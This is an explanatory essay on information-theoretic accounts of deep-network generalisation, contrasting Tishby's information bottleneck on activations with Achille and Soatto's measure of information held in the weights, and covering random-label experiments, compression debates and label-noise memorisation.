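# Information in a network's weights or in its activations: Achille and Soatto's PAC-Bayes account of generalisation

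## Background: generalisation, information, and where a network holds it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using labelled examples. The network is useful only if it also does well on examples outside the training data, which researchers call generalisation. Why very large networks generalise is an old question in learning theory. Some researchers explain it using information in Claude Shannon's sense, but they disagree about where in the network to measure it. Naftali Tishby and his collaborators looked at the activations, the outputs that a network's layers produce for a given input, while Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, looked at the weights. They argued that overfitting depends on how much information the weights retain about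 the training data, and that keeping this amount low leads to activations free of irrelevant detail.

### Training loss, test loss and the gap

The training set D consists of N pairs, each an input x with its label y. We assume the pairs are drawn independently from one unknown distribution. A loss function assigns a number to each prediction. The simplest assigns 1 to a wrong label and 0 to a right one. Training more often uses the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of log 10, about 2.30, on every example.

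The training loss is the average loss over D, and the test loss is the average loss over fresh examples from the same source. The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss. A classifier that mislabels 2% of its training images and 9% of new ones has a gap of 7 percentage points. A network with a small gap can still perform badly. With ten balanced classes, a network that gives every image the same label is wrong on about 90% of both training and new images, so it has almost no gap.

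Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that the generalisation gap averages zero for weights fixed in advance, because the training examples are then a fair sample. This no longer holds after training, which chooses the weights using the same examples on which it measures the training loss. The average gap comes entirely from the dependence of the weights w on the training set D, so it is natural to try to measure that dependence.

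### Networks that can fit anything

The older approach instead measured the flexibility of the whole class of functions that a network could express, for which the number of weights is a rough proxy. By that measure, a network with more weights than training examples should generalise poorly. Practitioners had long known that such networks often generalise well; *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces the observation back to work by Bartlett in 1996. An experiment that anyone with a graphics card could repeat then turned this minor problem for the theory into a serious one.

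Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with every training label replaced by a random one. They kept the images, the architecture and the optimiser settings the same. Training took only a little longer with random labels, although one would expect it to stall when there is nothing to learn. Every network fitted its random labels perfectly or within a fraction of a per cent, and then scored at chance on the test images.

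| Network (no explicit regularisation) | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Gap, true labels | Gap, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 9.78% | 14.25 points | 90.22 points |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 9.86% | 23.93 points | 89.96 points |
| Plain network, three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 10.48% | 47.61 points | 89.52 points |

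The gaps here are training accuracy minus test accuracy. In each row, the same number of weights goes with a modest gap on true labels and an enormous one on random labels. The true-label column is nearly as strong evidence against using parameter counts to predict the gap, because the Inception network and the plain one differ by about 5% in size but by a factor of more than three in gap. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes, with no retuning. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, write that training performance may let us deduce "nothing at all" about test performance.

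The experiment rules out several explanations, all for the same reason. Only the labels changed, so any quantity that does not depend on the labels has the same value in both runs and cannot explain the difference between them.

- The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. For simple threshold networks, Zhao shows, it grows at most slightly faster than the number of weights, and the resulting guarantee becomes informative only once examples are about as numerous as weights. The Inception network has some 27 weights for every image in the collection.
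- Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can match random labels on typical data. The experiment comes close to measuring it directly, and finds it near its maximum, where the guarantee permits any gap.
- Uniform stability measures how much the trained network can change when one example changes. By definition it takes no account of the labels.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, may reach only part of what the architecture can express, but that part is not simple enough to explain generalisation. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the networks fitted the random labels, which they could not have done if the reachable part were simple. Explicit regularisation, meaning deliberate measures against overfitting, does not account for most of the performance either. Random cropping of the images together with a penalty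 on large weights raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%.

These results show that any explanation of generalisation has to depend on the data and on the particular weights that training found. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the republished version of the paper, presents the experiment as a framework for examining proposed measures of generalisation. One measure it could be used to examine is I(w;D), the information in the weights.

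### Entropy, divergence, mutual information and data processing

Four standard definitions are enough here. Logarithms are natural, so information is measured in nats; one bit is 0.693 nats.

*Entropy*, H(a) = −Σ p(a) log p(a), is the average uncertainty about a variable, or equivalently the average length of the best code for it. A label chosen at random from ten equally likely classes has entropy log 10 = 2.30 nats, so storing such labels takes at least 2.30 nats each on average. A fair coin has entropy 0.693 nats. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.325 nats, because its tosses are easier to predict.

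*KL divergence* is the expected extra code length from using a distribution q when the true distribution is p: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)]. A code built for a fair coin uses 0.693 nats a toss on the biased coin, where the best code would use 0.325, so the divergence is 0.368 nats. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is also asymmetric, since using the biased coin's code for a fair coin adds 0.511 nats a toss.

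*Mutual information* is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(a;b) = H(a) − H(a|b), where H(a|b) is the average uncertainty about a that remains once b is known. If someone tosses a fair coin in the next room and an assistant reports the result correctly nine times in ten, the report reduces uncertainty about the toss from 0.693 to 0.325 nats, so it carries 0.368 nats of information. This matches the previous figure because mutual information is the average KL divergence from what one believed before hearing b to what one believes after. This identity later allows a KL divergence between distributions over weights to be used in place of I(w;D).

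The *data processing inequality* is the result that if c depends on a only through b, then I(a;c) ≤ I(a;b). If the assistant's report passes through a second, equally unreliable assistant, the message that arrives is right 82% of the time and carries 0.222 nats about the toss, down from 0.368. The recipient can't recover the lost information by processing the message further.

These tools already distinguish the two runs of the random-label experiment. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If the weights reproduce every random label when given the images, they have removed all the uncertainty in those labels, so I(w;D) is at least 50,000 × 2.30, or about 115,000 nats. True labels set no such minimum, because a clear photograph of a horse nearly determines its own label and the weights need not store it separately. This argument doesn't establish how much information a network trained on true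 labels does hold, which is harder to determine. 115,000 nats is about 21 kilobytes, whereas 1.65 million weights at 32 bits each take up 6.6 megabytes. The number of weights limits what a network could hold, but that limit is hundreds of times too large to distinguish memorising from learning. Achille and Soatto therefore proposed measuring complexity by the information in the weights and treating the number of weights only as an upper bound.

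### Past data and present input

A network takes part in two chains of dependence. Achille's lecture slides, *CS 103* (2019), draw them one above the other:

- training set D → weights w → the network's estimate of how labels depend on inputs
- new input x → activations z → predicted label

The slides associate overfitting with the upper chain and invariance with the lower one. Invariance means that the activations do not vary with a nuisance, which is something such as lighting or clutter that affects the input but carries no information about the label. The chains are connected because the weights produced by the upper one determine how x is mapped to z in the lower one. In *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) describe the weights as a representation of past data and the activations as a representation of data not yet seen. We care about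 how the network behaves on unseen data, but we have only past data during training.

So I(w;D) and I(x;z) measure different things. To compute I(w;D), one imagines drawing many training sets and training afresh on each, then asks how much can be learned from the resulting weights about which set was used. To compute I(x;z), one feeds many inputs to a single, fixed trained network and asks how much can be learned from a layer's output about which input went in. To see the difference, suppose only four inputs exist, all equally likely, and the training set labels each of them by a coin toss.

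A lookup table stores all four labels and returns the right one for each input. Its weights hold four coin tosses' worth of information about D, or 4 × 0.693 = 2.77 nats. Its activation is a single binary label, which can carry at most 0.69 nats about which of the four inputs it received. An untrained layer that copies its input to its output has weights that don't depend on the data, so I(w;D) is zero. Its activation identifies the input completely, so I(x;z) is log 4, or 1.39 nats. The network with more information in its weights has less in its activations, so any general link between the two quantities must come from assumptions about architecture, noise or training beyond the definitions themselves.

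The information bottleneck, a training objective that trades accuracy against retained information, can apply to either chain. This has caused a good deal of confusion, because two papers about "the information bottleneck in deep learning" may be discussing different random variables. Both quantities are also hard to use in practice. One training set and one trained network provide only a single draw of w, which is not enough to compute I(w;D). An ordinary network computes z from x deterministically, which can make the mutual information between input and output infinite, as Achille and colleagues note.

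### What it would mean for information to govern generalisation

The thesis examined here is that information in the weights governs the generalisation gap. "Governs" can mean at least three things, and writers on the subject switch between them without saying so.

It can mean that low information is sufficient for a small gap, whenever I(w;D) is small relative to N. Some theorems support this. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, a review by Simeone and Romano (2025), gives a bound under which the average gap grows no faster than the square root of I(w;D)/N, for losses without heavy tails. PAC-Bayes bounds similarly limit the gap, using a KL divergence between distributions over weights. If the weights hold no information about D, they are independent of it, so the average gap is zero. A network that has memorised random ten-class labels holds at least 2.30 nats per example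 however large N becomes, so more data does not tighten its bound.

The claim can mean that low information is necessary, so that a network holding a great deal about its training set must generalise badly. An upper bound on the generalisation gap cannot establish this. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a parallel point about classical theory, where a worst-case guarantee of success requires a simple class of functions, but success is still possible without the guarantee. Taken literally, the claim is false, because storing a copy of the training labels in spare weights that no layer reads would greatly increase I(w;D) in a good network without changing any of its predictions. A defensible version would have to count only information that affects the network's output.

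It can also mean that low information causes networks trained in the ordinary way to do well on new data. This is the most interesting of the claims and the hardest to test. Randomising labels raises both the information in the weights and the generalisation gap, but the change in labels could be driving both. A better test would leave the data alone and change the information, for instance by adding noise to the weights, although noise also alters other things, including the training loss. Zhang and colleagues found that regularisation can improve generalisation but is neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for it. Low information could likewise help without being the explanation.

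Sterkenburg and colleagues also complain that many recent explanations call some property of a trained network "simplicity" and rely on the word where earlier explanations relied on a theorem. This criticism applies less to information in the weights than to most candidates, because theorems connect that information to the generalisation gap. But those theorems show only that low information is sufficient for a small gap, so they don't establish that it causes one.

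The total may also be too coarse a measure, because generalisation may depend on the kind of information. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, trained vision models on CIFAR-10 with controlled noise that the models could learn only by memorising it. They then projected the weights onto the leading directions of the Fisher information, a matrix describing how strongly the network's output distribution responds to small changes in the weights. The projection separated performance on the general task from memory of the noisy examples. If this result holds widely, two networks with equal I(w;D) could have quite different generalisation gaps, depending on how much of the information describes structure that new images share and how much describes peculiarities of the training images.

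## The case for compressed activations

Tishby and his collaborators held that a network generalises because its layers drop nuisances, such as the grass and weather in a photograph of a horse, and keep what predicts the label.

### Sufficient and minimal representations

The activations z depend on the label y only through the input x, so by the data processing inequality, I(z;y) is at most I(x;y). A representation is *sufficient* if it reaches that limit, meaning it keeps all the information in the input about the label. The input itself is sufficient, so sufficiency alone does not require compression. A sufficient representation is *minimal* if no other sufficient one has a lower I(z;x). *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei, 2019) describes a minimal sufficient representation as the coarsest grouping of the inputs that loses no information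 about the label.

Suppose there are eight equally likely inputs x, four with label y = A and four with y = B. A layer that copies its input keeps 3 bits about x, including the 1 bit that determines y. A layer that outputs only the label keeps just that 1 bit, so it is both sufficient and minimal.

Real data rarely allow a compact representation that is exactly sufficient. Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek therefore relaxed the definition in 1999. They let z be a random function of x, and let it give up some information about the label if this saves enough information about the input. The best representation under these rules minimises the information bottleneck objective:

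H(y|z) + β I(z;x)

The first term, the remaining uncertainty about the label, is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor could achieve using z. The second is the information that z retains about the input, in bits, multiplied by β. With β = 0.1, the objective in the example is 0.3 for copying the input, 0.1 for outputting the class, and 1 for outputting a constant. If β is above 1, a constant minimises the objective on any data, because a representation never holds more information about the label than about the input. In Tishby's papers, the objective is I(x;z) − β′ I(z;y), where β′ is 1/β, so a large β′ favours keeping detail.

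At an optimum, the probability of assigning input x to a value z is proportional to p(z) exp(−KL(p(y|x)‖p(y|z))/β). Two inputs that predict the same label probabilities therefore have the same probability of being assigned to each z, however different they look. Raising β makes these assignment probabilities more similar for inputs that predict somewhat different labels.

### Why discarding detail should help on new data

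In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) applied this objective to the layers of a network. They expected compression to help because it leaves a learner fewer cases to tell apart. If z can take K values, a learner with N examples sees about N/K of them for each value, and must estimate from these how often each label occurs. The number of possible inputs doesn't matter once K is fixed. They cite a bound on how much the training sample can overstate I(z;y), which is proportional to K times the number of labels, divided by √N.

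A layer may have a vast number of possible outputs but produce only a few of them often. Tishby and Zaslavsky therefore replaced K with 2 to the power I(z;x), the number of cases that a representation holding that many bits can distinguish, so each bit discarded halves the number of cases. They concluded that "Compression is thus necessary for generalization", but an upper bound can show only that compression is sufficient. A network also doesn't learn the label for each value of z separately, since its later layers usually treat similar activations alike.

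### Two phases on the information plane

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, looked for compression in a network small enough to measure directly. Its input was 12 binary digits, representing 12 points spread over a sphere, so there were 4,096 possible patterns. The label depended only on features of the pattern that stay the same when the sphere rotates. These features divided the patterns into 64 groups, and a pattern's group was all a network needed to predict its label. Identifying a pattern takes 12 bits and identifying its group takes at most 6, while the label shares about 0.99 bits of information with the input.

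The network had up to seven fully connected hidden layers, narrowing from 12 neurons to 2. Its neurons used tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained it by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each update from a small batch of examples, and added no explicit regularisation. To measure information, they divided each neuron's output range into 30 equal bins, ran all 4,096 patterns through the network and counted which combinations of bins occurred. They repeated this for 50 random starting points, each time training on a random 85% of the patterns.

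Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted each layer as a point on what they called the information plane, with I(z;x) on the horizontal axis and I(z;y) on the vertical. In the fitting phase, which lasted the first few hundred epochs, or passes through the training data, the points moved up as the layers gained information about the label. Over the next several thousand epochs, the points moved left as the layers lost information about the input, while mostly still gaining information about the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this the compression phase, although the training loss had no term for compression.

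Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to noise in training. Until about epoch 350, the batches largely moved the weights in the same direction. After that, the training error was low and the differences between batches dominated, so the weights moved randomly in directions that barely affected the error. They argued that this random movement maximises the uncertainty about x given z, which is the same as minimising I(z;x). The trained layers also lay close to the best trade-off that the bottleneck objective permits, each for a different β. They believed that compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

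But when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, about 205 examples, the compression phase still occurred, and it removed information about the label. They described this as overfitting and attributed it largely to compression. So a falling I(z;x) isn't a sign of good generalisation unless we also know what information the layer is losing.

### The conjectured exponential bound

Shwartz-Ziv, Amichai Painsky and Tishby turned the counting idea into a formula in a 2019 manuscript. It appears in Shwartz-Ziv (2022), *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, and with information in bits,

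(generalisation gap)² ≤ (2^I(x;z) + log(2/δ)) / 2N.

The argument has four steps, given here for two labels and losses between 0 and 1.

1. Fix a classifier before seeing any data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, its training and test losses differ by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2ε²N).
2. For a collection of M classifiers, the probability that at least one is off by this much is at most M times larger. Setting the total equal to δ gives ε² = (log M + log(2/δ))/2N.
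3. If a classifier sees only z, and z takes K values, there are 2^K ways to assign labels. So log M is at most K.
4. An input with many components, each depending directly on only a few others, has about 2^H(x) typical values, which together carry nearly all the probability. About 2^H(x|z) of them share each value of z. Dividing gives K ≈ 2^I(x;z).

With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, a layer that retains 4 bits about the input would have a generalisation gap of at most 1.4 percentage points. The limit rises to 10.1 points at 10 bits and 81 points at 16 bits, which guarantees very little. While the exponential term dominates, removing one bit improves the bound as much as doubling the data. Classical bounds based on network size are less favourable. According to the manuscript, final hidden layers typically compress their input to a few bits.

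Steps 1 to 3 need a grouping of inputs fixed before the data arrive, but a network learns its grouping from those same data. The manuscript acknowledges that this can cause considerable overfitting, but claims that the diffusion of the weights prevents it. It also acknowledges that the count leaves out the very many different groupings that share the same I(x;z), but claims that ordinary training never encounters most of them. The proof doesn't establish either of these claims about gradient descent. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, call the bound a conjecture with an incomplete proof, cite a counterexample for learned groupings, and repair the bound by adding the information that the early layers hold about the training set.

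### ReLU networks that generalise without a compression phase

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the 2017 experiment with its original code and reproduced both phases (*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, 2019, first presented in 2018). They then replaced tanh with ReLU, which is more common in practice and outputs zero for negative inputs while leaving positive inputs unchanged. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, and the network performed about as well as the tanh version. They found the same contrast in larger networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a different method of estimating information.

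A model with a single hidden neuron explains the contrast. The neuron multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight and applies tanh, and the experimenter sorts its output into 30 bins. At a small weight, the outputs cluster around zero and occupy few bins. As the weight grows, they spread out and the measured information rises, though it can't exceed log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. At a very large weight, almost every output falls into the two bins nearest −1 and 1, and the measured information drops to about 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its measured information keeps rising. A tanh network whose weights grow during training will therefore appear to compress even without noise in its updates.

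Saxe and colleagues tested the noise explanation by computing each update from the whole training set, which removes the variation between batches. Compression was about the same as with batches. In linear networks, where they could calculate the information exactly, they found no compression, and generalisation did not depend on it.

Another of their experiments is more favourable to Tishby's idea. They gave a network some inputs that mattered for the task and others that did not. Information about the irrelevant inputs fell during training, but total information about the input, I(z;x), rose, so measuring the total alone would not have revealed the drop. The drop happened while the network was fitting the labels, not in a later phase.

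Defenders of compression replied that the measurements were at fault. Shwartz-Ziv objects that Saxe and colleagues set their ReLU bins by the largest activation in any layer at any point in training, although the scale of activations varies greatly between layers and epochs. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell adapted the estimator to the activations and averaged over 50 random starting points for each activation function. They found compression with several functions that do not level off at both ends, though less than with tanh. Some ReLU networks compressed, sometimes before fitting, while others did not. They also concluded that networks can learn without compressing.

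Compression also depends on the task. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) summarises work by Marylou Gabrié and colleagues, who found that ReLU networks can compress when the input contains both relevant and irrelevant information. The 2019 manuscript of Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues reports a related result for a 32-layer ReLU network on CIFAR-10, but that experiment showed a fall in an upper bound on the information between layers, and the information itself may not have fallen.

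These replies show that ReLU doesn't always prevent compression. The claim that networks need a compression phase to generalise still fails, because every side has measured some networks that generalise without one.

### Information in a deterministic network

A more basic objection to using I(z;x) is that an ordinary trained network is deterministic. For nearly all weights, a tanh layer gives different activations for different inputs, even if they differ only in a distant decimal place, so in principle one could recover the input from any layer. In the 2017 experiment, the true I(z;x) would therefore be 12 bits at every layer and epoch, whatever the network had learned.

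With continuous inputs, the mutual information between the input and a layer's activations is usually infinite. Alomrani (2021) explains in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications to Deep Learning* that Rana Ali Amjad and Bernhard Geiger proved this for a broad class of activation functions that includes tanh. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) conclude in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that the movements on the information plane therefore cannot be changes in mutual information. They come from the bins used to estimate it, and the compression disappears when the bins are fine enough.

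The network never uses the bins. Saxe and colleagues describe a family of linear networks that compute the same function, and so generalise identically, yet give different values for the binned information. A quantity that varies among networks that compute the same function cannot by itself determine the generalisation gap. They add that treating the weights as the random variable, as Achille and Soatto do, may avoid this problem.

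Tishby's group answered that real computers have finite precision, so some inputs do become indistinguishable. That is true, but 30 bins are far coarser than the arithmetic of any computer. Goldfeld, Van Den Berg and colleagues gave a better answer in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They added a small random amount to the output of every neuron, which makes I(z;x) finite and dependent on the weights, and developed an estimator accurate enough to follow it during training. The information did fall in their experiments, because inputs of the same class moved closer together in the space of activations until the noise made them hard to tell apart.

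Deterministic networks form the same clusters, and the binned measure tracks them. So the 2017 experiment detected real clustering of activations, not a loss of Shannon information. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review that Shwartz-Ziv co-wrote, acknowledges that results on compression have been inconsistent and reports that falling mutual information is essentially geometric compression. Clustering may still help a network generalise, but Goldfeld and colleagues presented evidence that compression and generalisation may not be causally related.

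Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, instead changed the quantity being measured. Their version is based on synergy, the information about an output that is available only from several input features together. Suppose an output is 1 when exactly one of two random binary digits is 1. Neither digit alone is informative, but together they determine the output, so the synergy is 1 bit. If the output copies one of the digits, the synergy is zero. Westphal and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments with five activation functions, including tanh and ReLU. The standard measure showed compression only for tanh, while theirs showed it for all five. They also observed consistent dynamics in larger image and language networks.

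This is hard to count as a defence of the original claim, because the dispute was about what each hidden layer retains. The new measure relates input features to the network's output and produces one curve for the whole network. Westphal and colleagues also still estimate information by binning, which they justify by saying that it is fast and that they want trends rather than exact values.

### Networks that discard nothing, and what ordinary ones lose

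In 2018 Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues built i-RevNet, an image classifier with invertible hidden layers. Anyone with the activations of a hidden layer can reconstruct the input, so the mutual information between activations and input, I(z;x), stays constant whatever the weights. Alomrani counts i-RevNet among the invertible networks that match the best conventional ones on real benchmarks. This counts against the claim that hidden layers must lose information for a network to generalise.

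Shwartz-Ziv replies with the hypothesis that invertible networks gradually separate relevant from irrelevant components, and that the final mapping from activations to a label then drops the irrelevant ones. This is plausible, and that step must lose some information because a choice among 1,000 classes carries at most about 10 bits. But every classifier discards information when it outputs a label, including one that has memorised random labels. The hypothesis therefore attributes generalisation to how the network arranges information rather than to compression in the hidden layers.

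Conventional image networks do seem to lose detail. In *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?*, Darlow and Storkey (2020) trained image-generating models to reconstruct the input from the hidden layers of a residual network, a deep network whose layers add corrections to what they receive. They used the reconstructions to measure information and found two stages of learning. Spiridonov and colleagues describe a later study in which Wickstrøm and colleagues found fitting and compression phases in VGG16, a 16-layer network, on CIFAR-10. They also cite a survey in which Geiger concluded that the choice of estimator profoundly affects such results.

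Spiridonov and colleagues measured how well a simple decoder could reconstruct each layer's own input from its output, one small patch at a time, in nine networks trained on ImageNet. This avoided having to estimate Shannon information. Their score is the share of the variation in unseen patches that the decoder recovers. Among layers whose filters cover more than one position, the score fell in seven networks from about 1.0 at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose at the final layer, from 0.49 to 0.79. These scores are lower limits on what the layers retain, because a better decoder might recover more.

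Compared with random layers of the same shape, trained layers had lower scores in some architectures and higher scores in others. The number of directions of variation in a layer's input, relative to its number of outputs, was a better predictor of recoverability, with a correlation between −0.55 and −0.91 in each network. Much of the loss of detail in these networks therefore comes from the shape of their layers and would occur without training.

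## The case for information in the weights

In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp argued in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* that a network generalises well if its weights contain much less information than the correct outputs of its training examples. They added the description length of the weights to the training loss. Achille and Soatto arrived at nearly the same penalty 24 years later by working out what lets a network lower its training loss.

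### Sending the weights as a message

Hinton and van Camp imagined a sender who has the training inputs and their correct outputs, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender trains a network, sends its weights, and then sends the corrections that turn the network's outputs into the correct ones. A more complex network needs shorter corrections but takes longer to describe. The minimum description length principle is to choose the network that makes the whole message shortest.

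The number of bits needed to send the weights depends on how precisely the sender states them. If the sender rounds every weight equally finely and uses a code built for a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around zero, the length of the message is a constant plus a multiple of the sum of the squared weights. Adding this length to the loss gives weight decay, a standard form of regularisation. Hinton and van Camp called this uniform precision "a terrible waste of bits", because a network may work just as well with some of its weights stated very roughly.

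Their alternative was to train a Gaussian distribution Q for each weight, with an adjustable mean and variance. The sender and receiver agree in advance on another distribution, P. Sending a weight drawn from Q then costs KL(Q‖P), by what they called the "bits back" argument:

1. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw a precise value w from Q.
2. The sender transmits w using the code for P, which takes −log P(w) nats plus a constant for the rounding.
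3. The receiver uses the weights and corrections to reconstruct the correct outputs, runs the same training algorithm, and so recovers Q. From Q and w, the receiver can work out which random bits the sender used.
4. Those bits could have carried some other message, so we subtract their length, which is −log Q(w) plus the same constant.

The average difference is KL(Q‖P). If P has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, the weight takes 1.93 nats to send. Raising the standard deviation of Q to 0.5 lowers this to 0.44 nats, but the added noise makes the corrections longer. Training balances the two lengths for each weight.

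Hinton and van Camp tried penalising the information in a network's weights on a task with very little data, predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements of each. Their network had 521 weights and only 105 training examples. On 420 other molecules, its squared error was 0.286 times that of always guessing the average. The same network scored 0.967 without a penalty, and the best network with weight decay scored 0.317, so the simpler penalty gave most of the improvement. The shortest combined description of the weights and errors came from a useless network that predicted the average for every molecule. They called this a "serious embarrassment" for the minimum description length principle or for their way of describing the weights. They avoided this solution by starting the penalty at 5% of its full strength and raising it gradually.

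### What makes up the training loss

Achille and Soatto began with the cross-entropy loss. They supposed that an unknown source θ generates the data. For photographs, θ might specify what horses and ships look like and how often annotators confuse them. They treated θ as a random variable with some unknown prior distribution. The source produces a training set D, made up of N inputs X and their labels Y, and training then draws the weights w from a distribution q(w|D). The total training loss, averaged over all this randomness, is

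H(Y|X,θ) + I(θ;Y|X,w) + KL(p(Y|X,w)‖q(Y|X,w)) − I(Y;w|X,θ).

- H(Y|X,θ) is the *intrinsic error*, the uncertainty about the labels that would remain for someone who knew the source exactly. Ambiguous images and annotators' mistakes both contribute to it.
- I(θ;Y|X,w) is the *missing information about the source*. It is zero if the weights have captured everything that the labels reveal about θ.
- The KL divergence, averaged over inputs and weights, is the network's *inefficiency*. It compares the probabilities q that the network gives to the labels with the best predictions p that anyone could make from its weights.
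- I(Y;w|X,θ) is the *memorised label information*, which is what the weights reveal about the training labels to someone who already knows the inputs and the source.

The proof takes three steps. The cross-entropy is H(Y|X,w) plus the inefficiency, by the definition of KL divergence. Conditioning on θ as well reduces H(Y|X,w) by the missing information, leaving H(Y|X,w,θ). This equals H(Y|X,θ) minus the memorised label information, by the definition of mutual information. The result holds for any training algorithm.

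Suppose there are ten classes and annotators give 20% of images a wrong label, chosen at random. The intrinsic error is then 0.94 nats per label, which is also the training loss per example of a network that gives each label its true probability. The first three terms are never negative, so the loss can fall below 0.94 only through the fourth. If training drives the loss to zero, the weights must hold at least 0.94 nats per example about which labels are wrong and which wrong class each was given. This information doesn't help with new images, because their labelling mistakes are different.

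Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, used this reasoning to derive a lower limit on training errors. For MNIST digits with 80% of the labels changed at random, a classifier must on average get at least 80% of the training labels wrong if its weights hold no information about the labels beyond what the inputs reveal. The limit drops to 40.5% if the weights hold 1 bit of such information per example. A low training error on noisy labels is therefore proof of memorisation, whatever the architecture.

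The decomposition does not account for every kind of overfitting. The memorised label information cannot exceed the intrinsic error, so it is zero if the source determines every label exactly. A lookup table of clean labels would make all four terms zero and still be useless on new images. The plain network in Zhang and colleagues' experiments had a large generalisation gap even with true labels, and memorised annotation mistakes are unlikely to explain much of it. The penalty that Achille and Soatto proposed is broader than the negative term that motivated it and would also apply to the lookup table.

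### A bottleneck on the weights

The obvious remedy is to add I(Y;w|X,θ) to the loss, which cancels the negative term and removes the reward for memorising. But nobody knows θ, and Achille and Soatto judged that even approximating this quantity is at least as hard as fitting the model. They replaced it with something larger. Training has access to the source only through D, so the information in the weights splits into two parts:

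I(w;D) = I(w;θ) + I(w;D|θ).

The part I(w;θ) is what the weights reveal about the source, and I(w;D|θ) is what they reveal about the particular sample. The memorised label information is included in I(w;D|θ), so I(w;D) is an upper bound on it. The new objective is

expected training loss + β I(w;D).

Achille and Soatto's objective has the same form as Tishby's, H(y|z) + β I(z;x), with the weights in place of the activations z and the training set in place of the input x. Their objective also follows from a PAC-Bayes bound.

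The multiplier β is the reduction in training loss, in nats, needed to justify storing one more nat of information. The lecture slides *CS 103* explain how to choose β by plotting the lowest possible training loss against the complexity of the model. At first the curve falls steeply, because a little added complexity captures structure that many examples share. Once the model has captured all the structure, it can only memorise, and each further nat stored lowers the loss by one nat. Memorising is therefore worthwhile if β is below 1 but not if it is above 1. Achille and Soatto tested this threshold on random labels.

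Structure can be worth storing at a much higher β. Suppose a rule takes 1,000 nats to store and lowers the loss by 0.1 nats on every example it applies to. If it applies to 50,000 examples, it lowers the total loss by 5,000 nats, so it is worth storing at any β below 5. If it applies to only 5,000, it lowers the total loss by 500 nats, and a penalty with β = 1 would remove it even though it is correct. Hinton and van Camp had only 105 examples, which may be why their shortest message came from a network that had learned nothing.

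The penalty also doesn't distinguish useful from useless information. Harutyunyan and colleagues split I(w;D) differently, into information about the inputs, I(w;X), and information about the labels given the inputs, I(w;Y|X), and argued for limiting the label part first. Label information reaches the weights only through the gradients, which determine how training changes each weight. They therefore trained a second network to predict the gradients without seeing the labels, and in one version of the method they used only these predictions to update the classifier. On the MNIST task with 80% wrong labels, the classifier's training accuracy stayed at 20%, the score it would get by always predicting the true digit, and it did well on clean validation images. Networks with dropout (randomly switching off units during training) or weight decay went above 20% by memorising, and generalised poorly.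 *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) points out, about a related method, that a KL penalty on the weights limits information about the inputs as well as the labels.

### A constant against a quantity that grows with N

Achille and Soatto expect I(w;D) to separate learning from memorising mainly because the two require different amounts of information as the training set grows. Learning the source requires only the information that D carries about θ, which is at most H(θ) however many examples there are, whereas memorising noise requires a fixed amount per example, so the total grows with the training set.

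The table gives the two requirements for ten classes. The figure of 10,000 nats for the source is an assumption made for illustration.

| Information needed in the weights | N = 5,000 | N = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| To learn the source, at most | 10,000 nats | 10,000 nats |
| To memorise the noise when 20% of labels are wrong | 4,700 nats | 47,000 nats |
| To memorise entirely random labels | 11,500 nats | 115,000 nats |

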